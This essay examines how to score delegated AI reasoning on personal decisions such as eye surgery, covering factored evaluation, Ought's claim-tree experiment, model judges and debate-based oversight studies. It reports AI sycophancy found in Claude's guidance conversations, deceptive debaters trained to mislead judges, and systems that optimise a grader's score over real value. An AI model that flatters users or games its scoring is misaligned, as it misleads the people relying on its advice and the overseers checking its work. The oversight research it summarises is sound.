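# Scoring delegated reasoning on personal decisions that have no verifiable answer

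## Why personal decisions have no answer key

Delegated reasoning means answering a question by splitting it into smaller questions, giving these to other people or to AI models, and combining their replies. The result is easy to check for a sum or a computer program, because someone can look up the right answer or run the code. Hard personal questions, such as whether to have an operation or change career, have no answer key to check against, so anyone evaluating a system on them has to score it in some other way.

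In a 2019 talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of Ought, a nonprofit that worked on making AI useful for open-ended questions, described someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. Many experts, human or machine, have relevant knowledge but care only about the score the person gives their answer. The score is a fee for a human expert or, in machine learning, a reward signal, the number that training teaches a system to increase. Stuhlmüller asked whether any arrangement could make these experts as helpful as one who cared about the person. He thought a full solution would have to assume more about the experts. Without further assumptions, their answers depend on how the person scores them, so if confident answers score higher, the person will get confident answers.

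In 2019, delegating reasoning about personal decisions to AI was mostly hypothetical. In an October update that year, Ought named "What career should I pursue?" as an example of an important open-ended question, and wrote that people knew how to use AI only for tasks with clear metrics or fast feedback. People now bring such questions to AI models in large numbers. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classified about 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026. Roughly 6% were from people asking what they should do in their own lives. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

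OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health as of July. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users did so, or over 200 million people. Many of them only want a lab result explained. Surveys offer slightly more direct evidence about decisions. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of US adults used AI chatbots in June 2026. Using the same survey, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% of adults use them for at least one of eight health reasons, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026) asked about monthly use and found 29%, up from 17% two years earlier.

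In Britain, the polling firm Ipsos (2025) found that 18% of online adults aged 16 to 75 had used AI for advice about personal problems. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Of those who used language models at least weekly, 31% used them for personal and emotional support, a category that included help with important decisions. These categories are broad, so the figures show little more than the scale of this use.

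### The surgery question as a tree

Delegated reasoning might split the choice between surgery and glasses into six sub-questions:

- (a) What are the options? Contact lenses, or waiting a few years, may belong on the list too.
- (b) How often does the surgery succeed, and how often does it cause complications?
- (c) How do this person's eyes and general health change those rates?
- (d) What does each option cost over ten years?
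- (e) How much does this person mind wearing glasses, compared with a small risk of lasting symptoms?
- (f) Given the replies to (a) to (e), what should the person do?

Different experts can work on the general rates and the costs at the same time. Whoever takes (c) needs the reply to (b) first, and whoever takes (f) needs all the other replies. The obvious comparison is with a direct answer from one person or model who doesn't split the question.

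Stuhlmüller gave two examples of direct answers. One was no, because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. The other was yes, because over ten years the surgery pays for itself and saves time. The person asking cannot tell which is better, but the tree makes it easier to see why they differ. The "no" rests on the complication rates and how this person weighs them (b, c and e), while the "yes" rests mainly on the costs (d). The two answers could still agree on all the facts.

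Some questions are much easier to check. Stuhlmüller's example was which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss. If one expert answers "appearance, cost, and risk of complications" and another answers "fraud and cancer risk", the person can read the posts and see who is right. Stuhlmüller hoped to work up from checkable questions like this to the personal decision itself, using a method called factored evaluation. A judge who can't tell which of two competing answers is better asks smaller questions about them. Those questions also get competing answers, and other judges choose between them in the same way, until the questions are small enough to check directly.

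### Three obstacles to an answer key

Three separate things stand in the way of a key. The best option depends on the person's values. The consequences come late, and nobody ever sees the road not taken. And the person asking knows less than those who answer. They do not weigh equally on every sub-question:

| Sub-question | Depends on values? | Late or unseen outcome? | Asker knows less? |
|---|---|---|---|
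| (a) Options | A little | No | Yes |
| (b) General rates | A little: what counts as success | Mostly no: researchers can count past patients | Yes |
| (c) Rates for this person | No | Yes: one person, one outcome | Yes |
| (d) Costs over ten years | No | Yes | Partly: prices are easy to look up |
| (e) Glasses against risk | Yes | Partly: the person has never had the symptoms | No, the reverse |
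| (f) Conclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Differences in values are the main reason these decisions have no answer key, as a toy calculation shows. Let *p* be this person's chance of lasting symptoms from surgery, *S* the amount they would pay to avoid having those symptoms for certain, *G* the amount they would pay to be rid of glasses, and *K* the extra cost of surgery over ten years of glasses. Leaving everything else aside, surgery is the better choice when *G* is greater than *pS* + *K*. With invented values of a 1% chance of symptoms, $100,000 to avoid them and $1,000 in extra cost, the threshold is $2,000. Surgery is then the better choice for someone who would pay $5,000 to be rid of glasses, but not for someone who would pay $500.

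Both people got the same replies to (a) to (d), and the replies could all be correct. But an answer key would be wrong for one of them whether it listed "surgery" or "glasses". A choice like this is a preference-sensitive decision, meaning that the options are all reasonable and the best one depends on what the person cares about.

Waiting to see what happens doesn't provide an answer key either. Stuhlmüller made this point about charitable causes, where results can take ten years or more to arrive and may still be hard to judge. With the surgery, the person also lives through only one of the options. If they have the operation and regret it, they can't compare the result with the ten years they would have spent in glasses. Researchers can mostly avoid this problem for the general rates in (b) by following many patients and counting outcomes, but it remains for the personal rate in (c). A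 patient who hears "2%" will either get lasting symptoms or not, and neither result shows whether 2% was the right figure for that patient.

A good decision can end badly, so people who study choices use the term "decision quality" for how well someone chose given what they could have known and what they value, regardless of how things turned out.

When outcomes can't be used to score a decision, the natural fallback is to judge the reasoning. That is hard too, because people delegate questions that others know more about. Stuhlmüller called this a tricky situation because the person can't just check the results and can't just check the reasoning. They can still say whether an answer seemed useful. Kikuchi and colleagues found that among Americans who use chatbots for health, 47% call the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too helpful or not at all helpful.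 Most of these people had no way to tell a correct answer from a plausible one, so their ratings are weak evidence that the information was right.

On (e), the trade-off between glasses and risk, however, the person knows more than the system. They are the nearest thing to an expert on their own preferences, so the system has to ask. A system that makes a recommendation without asking has guessed at (e), even if its medical knowledge is good.

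### Four things to score

A score could apply to the steps, the advice, the decision the person then makes, or how their life goes afterwards. In the surgery case, scoring the steps might mean checking the reply to (b) against clinical trials. Scoring the advice means judging the recommendation and explanation the person receives. Scoring the decision means asking whether the person, now informed, picked the option that fits their own answer to (e). Scoring life afterwards means asking the person years later about their eyesight, symptoms and regret.

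Scoring the advice can give a different result from scoring the decision. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision with real incentives after talking it over with an AI chatbot, after talking it over with another person, or with no advice. They judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but also more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree and flatter. In the chat logs, the AI advisers shared more facts and more often gave reasons for their recommendations. The donations did not differ between the three groups.

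Deciding on a donation differs from deciding on an operation, and other evidence points towards AI having more influence. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. But these people may have done the same thing without the advice. Anthropic acknowledges the same limitation in its own data, because transcripts do not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people did afterwards.

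Whichever of the four is scored, the score can be reliable without being valid. It is reliable if repeated or independent scoring gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Stuhlmüller mentioned the Facebook feed, which the company tuned for the attention people give it rather than the value they get from it. Minutes of attention are easy to count, and two people counting them will agree, but the count is a poor measure of value.

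Anthropic's work on guidance raises the same issue less obviously. Its researchers looked for sycophancy with an automatic grader (a grader is the person or model that decides whether an answer meets a criterion). The grader checked, among other things, whether Claude was willing to push back and whether its praise was proportionate. It flagged 9% of guidance conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships. Even if it sorted every conversation correctly, it would be a valid measure of sycophancy but not of good advice, because a reply can push back firmly against someone who is right. Anthropic says much the same, and lists what good AI guidance is and how to measure it among its open questions.

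### What the scores are for

How good a score has to be depends on its use. The least demanding use is choosing between systems, which only requires ranking them correctly. OpenAI works with hundreds of physicians who write realistic health scenarios and rubrics, which list the criteria for grading an answer and the points for each. On one such test, HealthBench Professional, every GPT-5.6 model scored higher than GPT-5.5. Someone building a delegated-reasoning system would want to compare its answers with direct ones in this way, to see whether splitting up the reasoning is worth the effort.

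A score needs to be more reliable when it is used to train a system than when it is used to compare finished ones. To reduce sycophancy, Anthropic had Claude write two responses to each of a set of invented relationship scenarios, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they matched the company's written account of how Claude should behave. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often on relationship questions as Opus 4.6, though Anthropic cautions that too much changes between models to credit the new training data in particular. A system in training is similar to Stuhlmüller's expert who cares only about the score. If graders slightly overrate long answers, they may still rank two finished systems correctly, but training on the same grades will produce longer and longer answers.

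The last use is deciding when to rely on a system. A ranking doesn't help with this, because the best of several systems may still not be good enough. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) treat this as a decision problem in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They point out that people sensibly delegate to financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and to doctors who spend less time on their case than they would like. In their model, the decision depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and its reach, meaning the options open to it and the problems it will face as a result.

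Herrmann and colleagues then prove that handing over every possible decision requires near-perfect agreement. Whenever the person would prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and values, the agent must prefer it too. Handing over a limited class of decisions requires much less agreement, and can make sense even when the agent's values differ somewhat from the person's, provided the agent knows enough more than the person does. The proofs assume that both the person and the agent maximise expected utility, which the authors concede rarely holds in practice, least of all for neural networks.

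In the surgery tree, accuracy matters most for the rates and costs in (b), (c) and (d), while a match in values matters most for (e) and (f). A person could reasonably leave the rates and costs to a system and do the weighing themselves. To know whether that is wise, they would need separate scores for the two parts, because an answer could get a high overall score just for getting the medicine right.

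## Checking each delegated step

Someone has to check each part of the answer on its own to score the medicine and the weighing separately. Factored evaluation does this, and its main advantage is that no judge has to understand the whole answer.

### How factored evaluation works

Stuhlmüller demonstrated an early version by asking whether Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp, could have worked. Two people played the experts and read a long article about the plan. One had to answer questions honestly, while the other had to write wrong answers that would fool a judge who hadn't read the article. One expert answered that the plan had fundamental problems, and the other that it could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it. One of the smaller questions that followed was whether the people who had built a small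 boat from the material for a television programme thought it would work at full size. The experts replied with competing quotations from the article, and it was easy to choose between them.

In January 2020, Ought published an experiment that replaced this back-and-forth with a fixed structure, the claim tree:

1. An expert writes a main claim.
2. The same expert adds subclaims that support it, and evidence for each subclaim.
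3. A second expert adds rebuttals, which are evidence meant to undermine particular steps.
4. Each judge sees one step. Some see a subclaim with its evidence and rebuttals, and estimate how likely the subclaim is to be true. Others see the main claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimate how likely the main claim is to be true if all the subclaims are.
5. The main claim passes only if every step passes. This is the weakest-link rule.

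In the surgery case, the main claim might be that this person should have the operation. A judge working on (b), the general rates, would see the statement that 1% of patients get lasting symptoms, a passage from a clinical trial, and perhaps a rebuttal that the trial excluded people with dry eyes. The judge wouldn't see the costs or any information about the person.

The "if" in the fourth item lets the judges work separately. If the 1% figure is wrong, the judge who sees the trial should fail that step, but the judge at the top should still pass the conclusion if it follows from the subclaims. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a paper on training models to check reasoning, instead counts everything after an argument's first error as wrong, because it is unclear what it would mean for a step built on a false one to be correct. That works for finding the first error, but the judge has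 to read everything up to it.

### The film-review experiment

Ought tested claim trees on 51 reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. For each review, an Ought employee acting as the expert read the text and wrote a main claim that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. Ought treated the expert's verdict as the correct answer. All the evidence and rebuttals were short quotations from the review, which the judges never saw in full.

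Every tree came in three versions. At depth 0 judges saw only the main claim, at depth 1 they saw it with quotations, and at depth 2 the tree also had a layer of subclaims between the main claim and the quotations. The analysis covers the 49 trees (24 with true main claims, 25 with false ones) for which at least four people had judged every step. Judges made 2,722 judgments on these trees, 1,552 of them at depth 2, where trees averaged 4.2 steps.

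Depth 0 was there to check that people couldn't simply guess, and they couldn't. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of the 51 right. The results for all three depths were:

| Depth | True claims passed | False claims passed | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
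| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 include the two trees the main analysis leaves out. Precision is the share of passed claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that passed, and accuracy is the share of all claims the method sorted correctly. Ought cared most about precision, because passing a false claim seemed worse than failing a true one.

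The precision of 0.91 is based on only eleven passed claims, and passing one more false claim would have lowered it to 0.83. Failing every claim without reading any of them would have been 51% accurate.

The bigger problem is that Ought chose two settings after seeing the data: how to combine the judges' estimates for a step, and how high the combined estimate had to be for the step to pass. For each depth, Ought picked the pair that passed the most true claims while keeping precision above 0.8. At depth 2 this meant failing a step if almost any judge put it below 23%. A more ordinary-looking choice, requiring the 25th percentile of the estimates to be above 50%, gave a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.59. Requiring a median above 75% gave an accuracy of 0.55. Ought reported that few settings worked well, and called the method brittle. So 0.69 is roughly the best the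 method could have done on these trees, and it would probably do worse on new ones with the same settings.

The extra layer of subclaims didn't clearly help either. Depth 2 did slightly better than depth 1, but some depth 2 judges also saw more text, and Ought concluded that its results don't show whether the two differ.

Ought then examined each error at the 25th-percentile setting. It counted nine false positives, meaning false claims that passed, although its published precision and accuracy imply eight. In eight of the nine, judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. Overly complicated steps also contributed to eight, since one tree could have several causes. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited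 to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out, because a rebuttal had to be a quotation and no quotation shows that something is missing.

Short quotations also misled judges about what the evidence meant. A review called some activists "kids" and "brats", so a claim that they were in high school looked reasonable. Details showing they were older, such as one having graduated from college, were scattered through the text and wouldn't fit into a short rebuttal.

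Twelve true claims failed (false negatives). Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight, and in five the main claim was less clearly true than the expert had thought. In six, the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect for a small tree. For example, a critic can spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, so no single sentence proves the point. Personal decisions involve plenty of evidence like this. Someone's dislike of glasses may come across in a dozen passing remarks, none of them strong enough to quote as evidence.

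The conditions were fairly favorable, since the experts chose claims that short trees could support well and the conclusions were never far from the text. But the judges disagreed so much that Ought suspected the task was unclear, and some judges saw several steps of the same tree.

### The arithmetic of the weakest link

The weakest-link rule can reject many sound arguments, especially long ones. Suppose each sound step passes with probability *p*, independently of the others. A sound argument with *n* steps then passes with probability *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.95, this probability is 0.77 for five steps, so the rule rejects almost a quarter of sound arguments of that length. The probability is 0.74 for the six sub-questions about surgery and 0.36 for twenty steps. In the film-review experiment, a recall of 0.42 with 4.2 steps per tree corresponds to a *p* of about 0.81.

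Suppose an argument has one bad step, which passes with probability *q*. The whole argument passes with probability *q* × *p*ⁿ⁻¹, or 0.41 if *q* is 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same. A sound argument is therefore *p*/*q* times as likely to pass as an unsound one, or 1.9 times here, whatever the value of *n*. Adding steps makes both sound and unsound arguments fail more often, but doesn't make the method better at distinguishing them. Splitting an argument into smaller steps only helps if it makes the bad step easier to spot.

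Using several judges per step changes both *p* and *q*. If five independent judges each pass a sound step 90% of the time and a bad step 60% of the time, a majority vote passes 99% of sound steps but also 68% of bad ones. Requiring all five to pass a step lets through only 8% of bad steps but 59% of sound ones, so a sound argument with five steps has a 7% chance of getting through.

When judges give estimates instead of votes, a scorer can combine them by taking an average or a percentile. The 25th percentile is the value a quarter of the way up the sorted list, so it depends mostly on the judges with the most doubt. The table below applies the average and the three rules from the film-review experiment to two steps of the surgery answer, with four invented estimates for each. For (b), the general rates, one judge objects and the rest are fairly confident. For (f), the conclusion, the judges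 are split.

| Rule | (b): 20, 70, 90, 90 | (f): 30, 40, 80, 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Average above 50% | 67.5: pass | 60: pass |
| 25th percentile above 50% | 57.5: pass | 37.5: fail |
| Median above 75% | 80: pass | 60: fail |
| 1st percentile above 23% | 21.5: fail | 30.3: pass |

If every other step passes, the answer passes under the average and fails under the other three rules, though which step is at fault depends on which of the three is used. Ought's judges tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Averaging would have let more false claims through, which is why the best setting gave so much power to the most doubtful judge.

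Voting can almost eliminate errors when each step has a clear answer that most voters get right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) had a language model solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. The model produced at least three responses for every move, a vote decided between them, and the full solution had no mistakes. By the *p*ⁿ formula, even a model that got 99.999% of moves right would have had almost no chance of doing this without voting. But a vote only corrects mistakes that most voters don't share, so if most judges overlook the same missing evidence, they will outvote one who notices it.

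The assumption that steps are independent is also doubtful. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors when they can see their earlier ones. From a manual review of three benchmarks for AI agents, it estimated that between 20% and 48% of failures fit this pattern. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises that work, the effect disappears when models reason before they answer. Delegation also avoids some of it, since a worker who sees only one sub-question doesn't see the others' mistakes. But a worker can still receive a wrong reply as an input. For example, whoever estimates this person's own risk (c) starts from the general rates in (b).

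### Models as judges

In its later work, Ought used language models instead of human participants. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert and colleagues described a workflow in which people inspect a model's intermediate steps, find the one that is failing and improve it. Since then, researchers have increasingly used models to judge the steps as well.

Mathematics is the best-studied case. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues had mathematical experts spend more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that leading models had written to competition problems. One of those models, Claude Sonnet 4, got over half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right. If its errors had been independent, probably none of its solutions would have been entirely right. Errors cluster, partly because the graders marked a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier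 mistake.

Pandit and colleagues then asked 29 models to grade the same steps. The best at the time, GPT-5, averaged 87% across correct and incorrect steps. The weak models accepted nearly every step, much as Ought's human judges had tended to believe what they were judging. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from a small model was barely better than taking one verdict, while letting the same model reason for longer raised its score from 60 to 71 out of 100.

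*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes the modern method closest to factored evaluation. A model first rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks, each with its premises, its conclusion and the reasoning between them. It then checks the blocks one at a time, assuming that any other results they rely on are correct. In another call, the model decides which of the possible errors are serious enough to count. The process can run several times, and one flagged error in any run is enough to reject the proof.

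A single run of the method caught 66% of the 24 errors that human referees had found in 16 research-level proofs, while a model that read each proof whole caught 54%. About the same share of each approach's complaints was justified (77% and 76%). The test was small, but the method also did better on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. Both approaches still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

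The rewriting seems to matter as much as the splitting. When Barkallah and colleagues skipped it and had the model grade each original step of the competition solutions in isolation, the results were worse than with the full method. A step taken out of ordinary writing often relies on things said elsewhere, so the judge can't tell what it is allowed to assume.

Medical advice is closer to the surgery question, and the results there are much less encouraging. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), Kohli, Zhou and colleagues gave a small model 40 real cases from paediatric urology and asked it to recommend the next clinical step, with its reasoning. Two physicians labelled the 305 segments of that reasoning as good only if they were clearly correct, so hedged and partly true statements counted as bad. Other models then judged the segments without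 an answer key. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 90% of the good segments but rejected only 41% of the bad ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rejected 15% of the bad segments. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 43%, though it had rejected 86% of the bad steps in competition mathematics.

Kohli and colleagues also propose an alternative, which they present as more reliable than direct judging. A model judges only whether some earlier segments support a later one. An ordinary algorithm then traces these links, and a claim passes if a complete chain of support leads back to the facts of the case. This method does reject more bad segments than direct judging, between 51% and 64% depending on the model, but it accepted only 52% to 59% of the good ones. Tossing a coin would get 50% on both, so the method is at best a small improvement on chance. It also checks only whether the reasoning is coherent, so if the first premise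 is false and everything else follows from it, the later segments can all pass.

### Four ways the surgery answer can fail

Some steps of the surgery answer are much easier to check than others. A judge can compare the list of options (a) with what eye clinics offer, the general rates (b) with published trials, and the costs (d) with price lists. For the personal risk (c), a judge can check whether the estimate fits the published rates for people with similar eyes, which is a weaker test than comparing it with a known answer.

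Only the person can answer (e), how much they mind glasses compared with the risk. A judge can confirm that the system recorded their reply accurately, but whether it asked well is a separate problem. Answering (f) requires weighing the risks against the benefits. In the toy calculation this was arithmetic, which anyone can verify, but most real answers won't give lasting symptoms a numerical value. They will contain a claim like "the risks outweigh the benefits", and a judge's agreement with it may reflect only the judge's own weights.

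It helps to separate four ways in which the answer could go wrong.

One kind of error is a wrong sub-answer. Suppose the reply to (b) gives the rate of lasting symptoms as 0.1% when the rate in the trials was 1%. In the toy calculation, this lowers the minimum the person must be willing to pay to be rid of glasses from $2,000 to $1,100, so someone who would pay $1,500 is told to have an operation they should decline. Step checks work best on this kind of error, because the mistake is stated in a single step and the judge can catch it just by comparing that step with a source.

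*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on which errors get caught. The researchers took 6,500 medical questions, each with a correct chain of reasoning, and made a second version of every chain with deliberate errors of 14 types. Eighty-six physicians reviewed the material. The researchers then trained a small model on similar examples to judge each step from the question and the reasoning alone. It caught 76% of the bad steps and passed 95% of the good ones in the same chains. GPT-5.4, the best of the 20 models tested without this training, caught 79% of the bad steps but passed only 74% of the good ones.

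The trained model caught 97.5% of altered numbers but only 67% of the steps in which the researchers had replaced a medical fact with a false one, so wrong sub-answers aren't always easy to catch. I expect much of the difference comes from the lack of a source, since an altered number often contradicts something else in the question or the reasoning, while a false fact may contradict only the medical literature. A judge of (b) who has the trial to check against is better able to catch a false fact. Even then, some errors are hard to spot where they occur, because, as *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out, a plausible step may only become suspicious once its consequences appear later in the reasoning. For example, a reply to (b) might count an operation as successful whenever the patient can see well enough to drive, which seems fine until (f) takes "success" to mean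 never needing glasses again.

An answer can also fail because nobody asked a necessary sub-question. The surgery tree has no branch for whether the operation would free this person from glasses. Someone who has their distance vision corrected in their mid-forties will probably need reading glasses soon anyway, which makes the operation less useful to them. All six replies could be correct and all six steps could pass without anyone raising this. No one is assigned to judge a missing step, so the person judging (f) would have to notice the gap unprompted, which Ought's participants failed to do in eight trees. The model that Zheng and colleagues trained had the same weakness. When they deleted a step that the rest of the reasoning depended on, it detected the resulting error only 53% of the time, its lowest rate for any error type. It detected 69% of missing safety checks, such as not asking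 about allergies.

Where a reference exists, an evaluator can look for gaps more directly. *MedGuideX* (2026) used case reports in which clinicians had written out their own reasoning, and measured the share of the clinicians' important steps that a model's reasoning also contained. A model trained on clinical guidelines recovered 63% of them, and GPT-5 recovered 51%. An evaluator could do the same for laser surgery with the questions a surgeon asks before agreeing to operate. This would catch the omission of reading glasses, but not of considerations peculiar to one person.

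Those peculiar considerations are also the ones most easily lost in delegation. Suppose the person mentioned at the start that they drive a lorry at night. The system sends their age and prescription to the worker handling (c) but leaves out the night driving. Glare around headlights is a possible after-effect of the surgery, and it would matter far more to this person than to most. The worker's reply may be good for the person described in the request, and a judge who sees only what the worker saw can't tell that anything is missing.

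Even strong models have trouble working from part of a case. In *ASCENT*, Choi, Kim and Lee (2026) split 3,078 medical exam problems so that the information arrives in stages, and found that models that do well on the complete problems do noticeably worse on these. Zheng and colleagues trained a model to judge reasoning steps, and it caught 81% of the steps that ignored the patient's circumstances. But when they replaced each question with one about a different patient and left the reasoning unchanged, 97% of the model's verdicts stayed the same. The model seems to have judged mostly from the reasoning itself, with little regard for the patient.

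A partial remedy, based on Barkallah and colleagues' blocks, would be to make the reply to (c) begin by listing every fact about the person that it relies on. The person could then see that night driving isn't on the list.

The last failure is combining correct parts incorrectly. Suppose the person says they would pay $500 a year to be rid of glasses, and the threshold over ten years is $2,000. The conclusion recommends glasses because $500 is less than $2,000, but $500 a year is $5,000 over ten years. A careful judge of (f) would catch this error, because they can see both numbers. Errors of emphasis are harder to catch. In one of Kohli and colleagues' cases, the model correctly noted that the patient had a mildly enlarged vein in the scrotum, a narrowed urethral opening and no signs of an emergency, but it drew the wrong conclusion about what to do. It leaned towards reassurance and no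 further imaging, whereas the physician thought the next step should include assessing the urine stream, follow-up imaging and possibly surgery to widen the opening.

Step checks help least with this kind of error, because the judge of (f) needs to see the other five replies and have a sense of how much each one matters to this person. That is nearly the same job as reading the whole answer and deciding whether it is good advice.

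## Trying the method on questions with known answers

An evaluator who can't tell whether the surgery answer is good can still test the procedure that produced it, using stand-in questions whose answers the experimenter knows and hides from the judge. If the procedure keeps leading judges to the right answer on these, that is some reason to trust it on questions where nobody knows the answer.

The judge has to know less than the experts, or the test shows only that people can answer easy questions. Experimenters usually arrange this by giving the experts a text that the judge never sees. Ought did this in its film-review experiment, as Stuhlmüller had earlier with the article on Project Habakkuk, a plan to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp.

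In that test, one expert was honest and the other tried to trick the judge with an answer that seemed plausible but was clearly wrong to anyone who read the whole article. The answer had to be clearly wrong because the experimenter could not score the judge if careful readers disagreed about it.

The judge first asked for the best argument for preferring one answer to the other. The reply was that the television programme *MythBusters* had built a boat from the material. The judge then asked how strong this argument was. One expert called it strong, while the other said some claims refuted it, including the claim that the builders doubted a full-size ship would work. That left two smaller questions, whether this claim would refute the argument if true and whether it was true. A quotation settled the second.

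Stuhlmüller acknowledged as a weakness that only the deceiving expert could earn a reward. The test relied on the honest expert to try hard anyway. He also wanted to widen the gap in knowledge by using experts who had read a whole book or knew physics.

### Debates between models

In most later experiments, the judge reads a debate between two experts who argue for opposite answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the experts were language models that could read a science-fiction story. The judges saw only a question about it, two possible answers and the arguments. Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases, and 88% with a debate.

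Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for example by having them write several versions of an argument and keep the most convincing one. More persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, but a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate. A judge with only one adviser can't tell whether that adviser is arguing for the right answer.

These results depended on a tool that marked whether each quotation came from the story. Without it, the debater with the wrong answer could have made up a different story. Someone judging a debate about complication rates can look up the trials, but has no text to check when the question is how much a person minds wearing glasses.

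More recent experiments use questions on which judges already have opinions, or on which the experts' advantage is greater knowledge rather than access to a hidden text. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. Debate raised their average accuracy from 63% to 70%, while a single adviser left it about the same. But in the 140 sessions where the person started with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, the person ended up with the wrong answer about half the time.

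Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments such as mirror life. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The table compares accuracy before and after help in the three experiments. For Khan and colleagues, "before" is the accuracy of judges who had no help.

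| Experiment | Judge | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% → 77% | 85% → 79% |

All of these questions had two answers, so guessing would get 50%. The debates in the newest experiment took people from somewhat worse than guessing to somewhat better, a much weaker result than 88%. Among other model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

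The judge may also contribute very little. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had weak models judge hard exam questions on which two stronger models disagreed and exactly one of them was right. The judges scored 20% alone and 49% after a debate, no better than choosing between the two advisers by coin toss. Two advisers who argued independently brought them to 57%. The best procedure, at 62%, had the advisers look for exactly where they disagreed and let them change their minds. The advisers then agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judges almost always accepted what they had agreed on, including their mistakes. So the 62% mostly measures how often the advisers settled on the right answer.

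*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. This helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation fits the earlier results, in which judges did best when they had verified quotations to rely on.

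### Split and direct answers on the same budget

A debate experiment compares a judge who has help with one who doesn't. Someone deciding whether to build a delegated-reasoning system needs to compare splitting the question with having the same model answer it directly. Both methods should also get the same amount of compute, because consulting six workers takes more than answering once.

Budgets are usually counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Let *A*(split, *B*) be the accuracy of a split system that uses *B* tokens, and *A*(direct, *b*) the accuracy of an ordinary direct answer that uses a smaller number, *b*. The difference between them has two parts:

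*A*(split, *B*) − *A*(direct, *b*) = [*A*(split, *B*) − *A*(direct, *B*)] + [*A*(direct, *B*) − *A*(direct, *b*)]

A split system can beat an ordinary direct answer because it splits the question or because it uses more tokens. In an invented example, a direct answer uses 2,000 tokens and is right on 70% of stand-in questions. A split system uses 2,000 tokens on each of six sub-questions and another 2,000 on deciding how to split, and it is right on 78%. If a direct answer with all 14,000 tokens is right on 77%, then seven of the eight points came from the extra tokens and only one from delegation. Comparing the split system only with the 2,000-token answer would credit delegation with all eight.

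A difference of one point is also hard to detect. If each system answered its own set of questions, distinguishing 78% from 77% with the usual 95% confidence would take about 13,000 questions per system. Having both systems answer the same questions reduces that number.

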